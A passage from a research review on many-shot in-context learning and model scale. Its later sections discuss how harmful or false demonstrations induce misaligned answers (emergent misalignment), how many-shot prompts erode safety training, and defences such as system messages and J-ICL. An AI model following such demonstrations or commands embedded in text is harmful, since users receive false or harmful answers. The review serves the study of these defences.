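To test this explanation, Bertsch and colleagues compared random demonstrations with ones a search program selected because they shared words with each question. On Banking-77, this selection raised accuracy over random selection by 51.5 points with one demonstration in the prompt, but by only 4.9 points with 1,500. This is consistent with a long random prompt already containing good matches.

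The original Llama 2, which had room for about 100 demonstrations, reached 93.2% on Banking-77 when a search picked them. The long-window version reached only 88.1% with up to 1,750 random demonstrations. The picked demonstrations had an unfair advantage, however, because the search could choose from all 10,003 training examples.

In a second test, the researchers blocked most of the attention between demonstrations while letting the new question attend to all of them. With 500 Banking-77 demonstrations in blocks of 50, accuracy fell only from 80.0% to 77.5%. They concluded that the model doesn't need to relate distant demonstrations to one another as it processes them.

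Each demonstration could attend to its own block, the first block and the two blocks before its own, so some had access to 199 others. When Bertsch and colleagues restricted attention to a single block, accuracy fell to 18.7%. Grouping demonstrations by label lowered accuracy on Clinic-150 by 25.7 points with 1,169 demonstrations. Models evidently benefit from processing nearby demonstrations with different labels together.

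The blocking test can't distinguish between copying a close match and combining evidence from the whole prompt either. For example, blocking attention between demonstrations wouldn't affect the toy model that Anil and colleagues analysed, even though that model averages over all the demonstrations equally, regardless of their similarity to the query.

Fine-tuning on the same data shows whether the examples still contained useful information when in-context accuracy levelled off. Bertsch and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B in two ways, by adjusting all its parameters and by training only a small set of added ones. In-context learning was generally better than the second method when examples were scarce, and on most datasets the second method never caught up. Full fine-tuning usually reached the highest accuracy, but it used many more examples than fit in a prompt. On Clinic-150, neither kind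 of fine-tuning beat in-context learning with the same number of examples. The comparison somewhat favours fine-tuning, because the researchers used test scores to choose the best stage of each training run.

### Demonstrations with worked reasoning

Matching labels is a poor strategy when the answer requires several steps. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 128 demonstrations, each with a worked solution, or chain of thought. A geometry demonstration was about 30 times as long as one from Banking-77, and 128 geometry demonstrations would take roughly 100,000 tokens.

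On classification tasks, ordinary instruction-tuned models improved steadily with more examples, as in earlier work. On mathematics and questions about detective stories, their accuracy was unstable and often fell. Even Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, sometimes lost accuracy as the prompt grew. Models trained to reason before answering did better, and two large ones, QwQ (32 billion parameters) and DeepSeek-R1 (685 billion), improved consistently on mathematics.

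The best comparison of sizes within one family is between two Qwen3 reasoning models on geometry problems. The last column gives accuracy when Chung and colleagues kept every question and answer but replaced every worked solution with the one from the first demonstration.

| Model | 16 shots | 128 shots | 128 shots, mismatched solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6% | 67.0% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 66.2% | 73.1% | 70.6% |

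The smaller model gained more points, but the extra demonstrations eliminated about a fifth of the errors in both models (22% and 20%). On this evidence, the larger model started at a higher level, but size hardly affected the share of errors eliminated. But the larger model has less than twice as many parameters, so a modest effect of size could easily go unnoticed. Chung and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, a similarly narrow range.

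The larger model's accuracy was 66.2% with 16 demonstrations, 65.8% with 32 and 65.1% with 64, then jumped to 73.1% with 128. Stopping at 64 would have made extra demonstrations look useless. On the detective questions, the same model's accuracy fell from 76.0% to 72.7% between 16 and 128 demonstrations, so longer prompts don't always help reasoning models.

Chung and colleagues argue that the models learned procedures from the worked solutions, because mismatched solutions lowered accuracy at 128 shots but not at 16. The drops were only 1.3 and 2.5 points, and the scores probably have standard errors of about 2 points. With mismatched solutions, the smaller model kept most of its gain from the longer prompt and the larger one kept about half. Much of the improvement must therefore have come from other parts of the prompt, such as the questions and final answers.

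Evidence against the similar-example explanation is stronger on these tasks. For each question, Chung and colleagues selected either the most or the least similar training questions. Similar examples helped on Banking-77, but on geometry, number theory and the detective questions they gave worse results than dissimilar or unselected examples, averaged over five models. Two problems can look alike but require different methods, so a worked solution to one can mislead a model about the other.

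The order of the demonstrations also mattered more as prompts grew, whereas in the classification experiments it mattered less. Chung and colleagues therefore devised an ordering that avoids abrupt changes between consecutive demonstrations. With this ordering, the geometry score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 81.2% with 16 demonstrations to 76.0% with 128, while Qwen3 14B's rose from 65.6% to 73.9%. The stronger model peaked earlier, but its size isn't public, so this doesn't show that size was the cause.

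### Whether stronger models gain less

Dwivedi and Soni argue in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) that strong models benefit less from demonstrations because they already have good priors. They asked five models to sort 200 news articles into four topics, with at most eight demonstrations. The table gives macro-F1 scores as percentages.

| Model | 0 shots | 1 shot | 2 shots | 8 shots |
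|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.6 | 89.6 | 92.2 | 91.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.5 | 82.5 | 87.5 | 89.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.5 | 86.5 | 86.6 | 55.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.7 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.7 | 75.7 | 63.5 | 78.1 |

The largest gains were 34 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, 5 for GPT-4o-mini and 4 for Gemini. Much of this difference is a ceiling effect. Fine-tuned classifiers reach about 94% accuracy on this dataset, so Gemini had perhaps five or six points left to gain. At its best, Llama closed 82% of the gap between its starting accuracy and 94%, compared with 55% for GPT-4o-mini and 66% for Gemini.

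The rest of the difference is also weak evidence about learning speed. Llama 3.1 8B made almost its entire gain with the first demonstration, and the second added only 0.2 points. Dwivedi and Soni think the model learned from the first demonstration what form the answer should take. The improvements in GPT-4o-mini and Gemini weren't statistically significant, so they can't support a precise comparison.

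The choice of demonstrations might explain why Llama 3.3 70B got worse, which a ceiling can't. A prompt with one, two or three demonstrations can't include all four topics, and a model that learns from them might avoid the missing ones. Dwivedi and Soni also used only one set of demonstrations, sorted by topic, so the drop may be specific to that set.

The scoring may also be unreliable. The program that extracted topics from the models' answers initially failed on many of the 70-billion-parameter model's longer replies, and correcting it raised the five-shot score from 25.6% to 78.5%. But the corrected program accepts the first topic word it finds in a longer reply, so an answer that mentioned "business" while explaining why an article belonged under "World" would count as "Business". Some of the remaining drop could therefore be a scoring error.

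The two Llama models come from different releases, and Scout has a different internal design, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size. Eight demonstrations are also far too few to show what happens with hundreds.

### Falling behind an ideal learner

Diminishing returns are normal, because each new example usually adds less information than the last. To tell whether a model wastes information, one has to compare it with a learner that wastes none. Joo and Klabjan (2025), in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, did this with small transformers trained to predict points on randomly generated wavy curves. They knew exactly how the curves were generated, so they could calculate the predictions of an optimal Bayesian learner. Their measure is a ratio:

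performance ratio = shots the transformer needs / shots the optimal learner needs

The ratio is the number of demonstrations the transformer needs to reach a given average error, divided by the number an optimal learner needs to reach the same error. A ratio of 1 means the transformer is as efficient as any learner could be, and 1.5 means it needs 50% more demonstrations.

For easy targets, which took about 19 demonstrations or fewer on average, the ratio was at most 1.1. It rose to about 1.2 for harder targets and 1.45 for those near the lowest error the transformer achieved. Simpler statistical methods that commit to one description of the curve did worse than the transformer with few demonstrations but overtook it later. The transformer failed to reach the hardest targets in about a fifth of cases, even with three times as many demonstrations as the best method needed.

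Joo and Klabjan explain the rising ratio by splitting the transformer's avoidable error into two parts. One part comes from having too few examples, and even the optimal learner has it. The other, the excess error, is what the transformer adds. In their experiments, the first part shrank while the excess error stayed roughly constant, so the excess error made up a growing share of the total.

In a rough version of their calculation, the optimal learner's error is C/√n and the transformer's is C/√n + ε, where ε is the excess. Reaching a target error q then takes

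n = (C / (q − ε))²

The next table uses this formula with C = 1. It compares the optimal learner with two invented transformers, one of which has half the excess error of the other.

| Target error | Optimal learner | Excess of 0.05 | Excess of 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 shots | 5 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 45 | 33 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 400 | 178 |
| 0.06 | 278 | 10,000 | 817 |

The excess behaves like the floor in the fitted laws, so it matters mainly for demanding targets.

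Increasing the model's size had about the same effect as moving one column to the right. Joo and Klabjan multiplied the standard model's layers, attention heads and width by 0.5, 2 and 3, which by the usual count gives models with about 1 million to 250 million parameters. Larger models had less excess error, but adding demonstrations still didn't shrink it towards zero. A bigger model would therefore need fewer demonstrations to reach a hard target, and its error would level off at a lower value.

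The standard model was trained on prompts of up to 50 demonstrations, and its excess error rose sharply once prompts exceeded about 100. Larger models' error rose sharply at about the same point. Training on prompts with 100 or 200 demonstrations helped more than increasing model size, and it reduced excess error mainly on long prompts.

This compares model sizes directly within one design, but at a single noise level and on a task very different from language. Joo and Klabjan call the inefficiency intrinsic to in-context learning, and their proof assumes that the excess error never falls below some positive amount. Experiments would have to show whether that assumption holds for large language models. Chlon and colleagues measured a similar excess in two Qwen2.5 models and found it very small after 256 examples of a two-outcome sequence, although that is a much easier problem.

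### Long windows and how models acquire them

Language models also get worse near the limits of their context windows. Before fitting their law for training compute and prompt length, Montgomery and colleagues tested how well Llama 2 models with extended windows could find facts planted in long texts. In the versions with 128,000-token windows, accuracy fell from 78% at 4,000 tokens to 13% at 128,000 for the 7-billion-parameter model, and from 82% to 16% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The larger model was 2 to 6 percentage points ahead at every length, but its accuracy declined in much the same way. The comparison is within one model family, but it tests finding a planted fact, which is not the same as learning a task.

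The law's fitted exponents imply that going from half of the maximum score to 95% of it takes about 14 times as much context for arithmetic, 3.7 times as much for common-sense questions and 1.6 times as much for translation. Extra demonstrations therefore keep helping much longer in arithmetic. The law assumes that these multiples are the same for models of every size, so it can't show whether model size changes the point where the curve flattens.

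Training a model to handle a long window may make it worse at tasks with few or no examples. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, point out that long-window versions of two model families, Phi-3 and OLMo 3, scored lower than the short-window versions on ordinary zero-shot and few-shot tests. They suggest that when useful information is always available in the context, training puts less pressure on a model to store it in its parameters.

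One study trained models with 20, 55, 259 and 750 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens from books, varying only the length of the training passages at each size. Scores on language understanding and multiple-choice questions peaked at passages of about 2,048 tokens and then declined, while prediction of ordinary text was best at about 8,192. The same rise and fall appeared at all four sizes, so larger models didn't avoid the decline, at least within this range.

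These tests contained no demonstrations, so they can't show whether size changes how many are useful. A smaller experiment by Uzunoglu and colleagues comes closer to testing this. They trained models with 0.3 to 7.5 million parameters on simple rules, with varying numbers of demonstrations in each training prompt. They then tested the models with demonstrations that followed either the correct rule or a consistently wrong one. On operations with bits and strings, models trained with more demonstrations relied more on those in the test prompt, and the wrong rule hurt their performance more. On arithmetic with remainders, the number of demonstrations in training made no difference.

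## What faster learning means for biased and unwanted examples

A model that learns quickly from good examples may learn just as quickly from bad ones. The effect depends largely on what is wrong with the examples. Their labels may be skewed or wrong by accident, as when a batch of customer messages happens to contain only complaints. The labels may be correct but fit a misleading cue as well as the intended rule. Or someone may have chosen the examples to make the model give false or harmful answers. Researchers have compared model sizes in all three situations, though rarely with more than a few dozen examples.

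### Skewed and irrelevant labels

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested what happens when every demonstration in a prompt has the same label. The main task was to name an animal from a description such as "barks, fetches sticks". Six models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters and no instruction tuning, each received eight demonstrations. When all eight had the label "cat", the models ranked "dog" above "cat" for descriptions of dogs at most 12% of the time. With equal numbers of cat and dog labels, they did so 51% to 86% of the time.

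Answering "cat" can be reasonable when every answer in the prompt is "cat", so Liu also tried labels that followed no rule, shuffling five irrelevant words ("foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb") among the demonstrations. Four models put 42% to 67% of their probability on these five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu concludes that models treat the labels in a prompt as a complete list of permitted answers, whereas a Bayesian learner would have ignored these uninformative labels.

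The second part of this conclusion is doubtful, because a Bayesian learner could reasonably infer that answers in this prompt are nonsense words. The low probability of "dog" is also less striking when compared with results from a version of the task with four animals. Without any demonstrations, three of the models gave the correct animal a probability of at most 0.2%, since a description can continue in many ways. Demonstrations with balanced labels raised this probability to between 33% and 82%. The nonsense labels may therefore have failed to raise the probability of "dog" rather than lowered it.

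Size made little difference to accuracy when all the labels were the same. Five of the six models fell to 0% or 1%, and the 3-billion-parameter Llama fell to 12%. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 had the largest drop, 86 percentage points, but only because it had the highest accuracy with balanced labels. Liu acknowledges that the claim about larger models rests on one 8-billion-parameter model.

The evidence for longer prompts is weaker still. Liu tried 16 demonstrations only on the 1-billion-parameter Pythia. Its accuracy stayed at 0%, but it also did worse with balanced labels than it had with fewer demonstrations. Long prompts should rarely have only one label by chance anyway. If 90% of a dataset has one label, eight random demonstrations will all have that label 43% of the time, while a hundred will do so about once in 38,000 prompts. A hundred demonstrations would still be heavily skewed,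 but Qwen3 8B kept an accuracy of 42% when one of its eight demonstrations had a different label.

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, provide a better comparison of sizes, although they put only a single word or sentence before each question. They measured how much this raised a wrong answer's logit, the raw score that a model converts into a probability. In the Cerebras-GPT family, an irrelevant word such as "Calculator" raised its own logit by 0.82 in the smallest model (111 million parameters) and by 1.97 in the largest (13 billion). A false statement, such as that Munich is the capital of Germany, raised the false answer's logit by 9.69 in the smallest model and by 2.30 in the largest. The Pythia models followed the same two trends.

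Larger models copied meaningless words more but gave less weight to a single false statement. In the experiments on flipped labels, however, large models were often the ones that followed demonstrations against their own knowledge. Both results are possible if larger models have stronger priors and also draw more evidence from each example. Such a model would resist one false sentence, but 32 consistent demonstrations could still override its priors sooner than a smaller model's.

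### A cue that happens to fit

Correctly labeled examples can also mislead a model. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) gave models four demonstrations and added a neutral word or sentence to every one with a particular label, such as every positive review, so that both the review and the added text predicted the label. They then added the same text to test reviews with the opposite label, so a model that relied on it would get them wrong.

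Tang and colleagues report that larger models generally lost more accuracy. The table shows their results for the OPT family, averaged over four datasets and two kinds of cue.

| OPT model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with misleading cue | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters | 84.1% | 64.9% | 19.2 |
| 2.7 billion | 82.7% | 64.6% | 18.2 |
| 6.7 billion | 86.8% | 67.3% | 19.5 |
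| 13 billion | 90.0% | 64.1% | 25.9 |

Only the largest model lost noticeably more accuracy than the others, mainly because it was more accurate without the cue. With the cue, all four models had about the same accuracy, so being the best at reading the reviews did not protect the largest model. On two other tasks that involved picking out a name or date from a sentence, the largest OPT model lost less accuracy than the smallest in every comparison.

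It is also unclear whether the models gradually learned the cue. The drop generally shrank as the number of demonstrations rose from two to eight. In prompts with eight demonstrations, a cue that appeared in one of them caused a larger drop than a cue that appeared in four. If models were accumulating evidence for the cue, the drop should have grown both with more demonstrations and with more appearances of the cue.

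The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, produced a purer example called hindsight neglect. The model has to decide whether a bet was worth taking. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the demonstrations are all correctly labelled, but every good bet in them won and every bad bet lost. The labels therefore fit two rules, one based on the bet's expected value (the average gain or loss its odds imply) and the other based on its outcome.

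Suppose someone takes a bet with a 90% chance of losing £100 and a 10% chance of winning £50, and wins. The expected loss was £85, so the bet wasn't worth taking, but a model that had learned to rate bets by their outcomes would rate it as a good one.

More demonstrations of the same kind can't correct this mistake. In the Bayesian law, a demonstration changes the odds between two rules only if the rules give it different probabilities. Here both rules predict every label, so the odds stay at their prior value however many demonstrations the prompt contains and however efficient the model is. The demonstrations can only rule out alternatives such as guessing. A better learner whose prior favours the outcome rule will be consistently wrong, while a model that learns nothing from the demonstrations will be right about half the time.

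This matches the general explanation in *Inverse Scaling* (2023), McKenzie and colleagues' report on the contest results. They think that on several of the winning tasks, small models answer almost at random, while larger ones can do an easier "distractor task" but not yet the intended one. Performance might recover in even larger models.

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) found such a recovery when they tested PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters on the contest's 11 tasks. The largest model had about 4.5 times as much training compute as any in the original comparison. As size increased, performance fell and then rose on six tasks, including hindsight neglect, fell throughout on four, and rose throughout on one. If the Bayesian account is right, the recovery on hindsight neglect came from a better prior, because faster learning from those demonstrations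 could not have produced it.

### Examples that teach false rules or unwanted behaviour

Deliberately false demonstrations usually agree with one another, so a model can learn a consistent rule from them. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a test of 3,500 questions from 700 false theories. In one example, three demonstrations calculate force from an object's final velocity instead of its change in velocity. The model must then give the actual average force on a 4-kilogram object that speeds up from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds. The false rule gives 24 newtons, and the correct answer is 8. The wording suggests that the theory is somebody's private idea, without stating that it is false.

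Among answers that matched either the true rule or the false one, Li and colleagues measured the share that matched the true rule. That share fell from 27.6% for the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 24.1% for the one with 14 billion, while the score on a separate test of ordinary in-context learning rose from 44.9% to 72.3%. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters were still at 27.7% and 27.5%, so the decline depends on the largest model alone. The results suggest that size didn't help, but they are weaker evidence that it did harm.

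Removing the demonstrations raised the share of true answers by an average of 30 percentage points, compared with 8 for removing the statement of the theory. Newer and more capable models were also susceptible. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave true answers 55.1% of the time, and five models from other developers did so between 13.6% and 44.8% of the time.

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that the internal representations of Google's Gemma 3 models shifted somewhat less over a conversation in the 12-billion-parameter version than in a larger one, and hardly at all in the 4-billion-parameter version. The paper links this to a general tendency for larger models to adapt more readily to context, with both good and bad results.

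Harmful examples may also affect answers on subjects they don't cover. Afonin and colleagues reported that examples of bad behaviour in one narrow area could lead models to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and first observed it after fine-tuning. In a follow-up, *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depended heavily on the model. Examples of bad advice led Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to give misaligned answers to about 30% of a broad set of questions. Grok 4.1 was also susceptible, but GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 were not.

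The format of the bad advice mattered as well as its content. When the same advice appeared as reference documents, Gemini gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time.

More examples did not steadily strengthen the effect. In Gemini, it was strongest with two to eight demonstrations of bad financial advice and weakened in longer prompts as the model refused more often. Openly available Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent effect even with 128 demonstrations, and mostly refused or became incoherent. These results can't show how model size changes the effect, because the developers of the susceptible models don't publish their sizes. But they are a reason not to assume that every unwanted behaviour follows a power law in the number of demonstrations.

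### Why safety training might protect larger models less

When unwanted answers follow a power law, the exponent determines how much protection safety training provides. Anil and colleagues found that safety training raised the starting level of the curve for unwanted answers without reducing the exponent. If the curve has no floor, the number of shots needed to reach a given NLL is proportional to C^(1/α). If safety training doubles C and leaves α unchanged, it multiplies that number by 2^(1/α), which is 32 when α = 0.2 but only about 5.7 when α = 0.4. The table applies this calculation to two of the invented models from the first section, both starting with C = 2.

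| Invented model | Shots to reach NLL 0.5 before safety training | After safety training | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, α = 0.2 | 1,024 | 32,768 | 32-fold |
| Larger, α = 0.4 | 32 | about 181 | 5.7-fold |

After safety training, the small model's demonstrations would no longer fit in a million-token window at 100 tokens per shot, while the larger model's would still fit easily. The larger model's number of shots would also rise 32-fold only if safety training quadrupled its C.

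This calculation assumes that the curve has no floor and follows the power law as far as the target, that safety training has the same effect on C at both sizes, and that the larger model has the higher exponent. The last assumption has some support because Anil and colleagues found larger exponents for unwanted answers in larger models. But the values 0.2 and 0.4 are illustrative. With exponents of 0.20 and 0.22, the increases would be 32-fold and 23-fold.

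A floor below the target raises the number of shots needed but doesn't change these ratios. If the larger model had a floor of 0.25, it would need 181 shots before safety training and 1,024 after. If the floor were at or above the target, the model couldn't reach the target with any number of shots. Safety training that raised the floor could therefore protect a fast learner far better than training that only raised C. Post-training may sometimes raise the floor, as the fits by Arora and colleagues suggest it did for harmful requests in Llama 3.1 8B.

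The result also depends on which law is right. In the bounded power law, safety training could instead raise n_c, the number of shots at which the curve begins to fall steadily. Doubling n_c would double the number of shots for every model, whatever its exponent. In the Bayesian law, reducing the prior adds a fixed number of shots instead of multiplying the total. With the values used earlier, cutting the prior from 1% to 0.01% adds about 114 shots when efficiency is 0.1 and about 57 when it is 0.2. The faster learner still gets less protection, but the difference is twofold, a much smaller ratio than that between 32 and 5.7.

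### Corrective examples

Fast learning can also help a model recover from a mistake. Larger models generally gained more from corrective demonstrations in the image experiments, and Wei and colleagues found a similar result with text. They added one correctly answered example to the four contest tasks on which PaLM had kept getting worse with size. Performance then recovered in the largest models on three of the tasks and no longer declined with size on the fourth. The 540-billion-parameter model improved on all four, but on three of the four it was still worse than the 1-billion-parameter model or not much better.

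The position of a corrective example can matter more than its share of the prompt. Liu found that when seven examples had the wrong label for the question, one with the right label raised accuracy from 0% to 100% if it came last but had no effect if it came first.

Examples can also help a model focus on relevant features. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), several models became worse at predicting grades the longer they reasoned, apparently because they focused on irrelevant information. With a few examples in the prompt, every model predicted more accurately, however long it reasoned. This experiment varied reasoning length rather than model size.

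None of these experiments measured how many corrective examples models of different sizes need to undo hundreds of bad ones. The Bayesian law predicts that faster learners would need more. Suppose a prompt contains 300 bad demonstrations and each corrective one cancels one of them. With a prior of 1% for the unwanted task and an efficiency of 0.1, a model reaches even odds after 113 bad demonstrations, so it would need 187 corrective ones to return to that point. At twice the efficiency, it reaches even odds after 57 bad demonstrations and would need 243 corrective ones to return.

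Each corrective example affects a faster learner more, but so did each bad one, and the model's prior offsets fewer of the bad examples. The law doesn't include their order, so it can't explain the strong effect of the last example in Liu's experiment. If recent examples affect the model much more than earlier ones, a few corrections at the end of a long prompt might be enough to offset the bad ones.

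### Giving less weight to untrusted context

A developer can also try to make a model distinguish between learning a rule and accepting that it applies. One way is to use a system message, a developer instruction that models are usually trained to prioritize over the rest of the prompt. In tests on Gemini, Liu and colleagues used one to mark the harmful examples as untrusted evidence. Misaligned answers fell from 40–56% to zero out of 105 in each of four conditions.

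Zero out of 105 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, or higher if similar questions tend to get similar answers. The researchers also didn't test attacks designed to get around the message. Results from older models suggest that size alone may not solve this problem. One contest task in *Inverse Scaling* asked models to repeat or capitalise sentences and ignore any commands inside them. Medium-sized models learned the pattern from the demonstrations, but larger ones increasingly obeyed the commands.

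Li and colleagues tried to change the model itself with J-ICL, a method that fine-tunes it on two kinds of prompt. In some, the demonstrated rule applies to the question, and in others the wording indicates that it doesn't, so the model has to use what it already knows. The table compares the share of true answers on their test of false theories with that of symbol tuning, the earlier method of training on arbitrary labels.

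| Model | Before training | After symbol tuning | After J-ICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 27.7% | 26.4% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.5% | 9.8% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 24.1% | 8.3% | 36.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 20.3% | 43.3% |

Within the Qwen3 family, J-ICL made no difference at 4 billion parameters and helped most at 14 billion. The largest of the three models went from the least resistant to false rules to the most resistant. Symbol tuning did the most harm to the two larger Qwen3 models. So the relationship between size and susceptibility depends on training and can reverse.

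J-ICL raised the models' scores on ordinary in-context learning by 5 to 6 percentage points, so it didn't work by making them ignore their prompts. Part of its benefit could come from familiar phrasing, since the training and test prompts hint in similar ways that a rule doesn't apply. But when the researchers reworded these hints in the test, Qwen3 8B still gained an average of 5.1 points, down from 6.4 with the original wording. The protection is far from complete, since even the best model in the table gave the false rule's answer more often than the true one.

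Other defensive training has done more harm. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) examines agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, after they were trained to resist malicious text. Some lost basic abilities and failed at the first step, before encountering any outside text.
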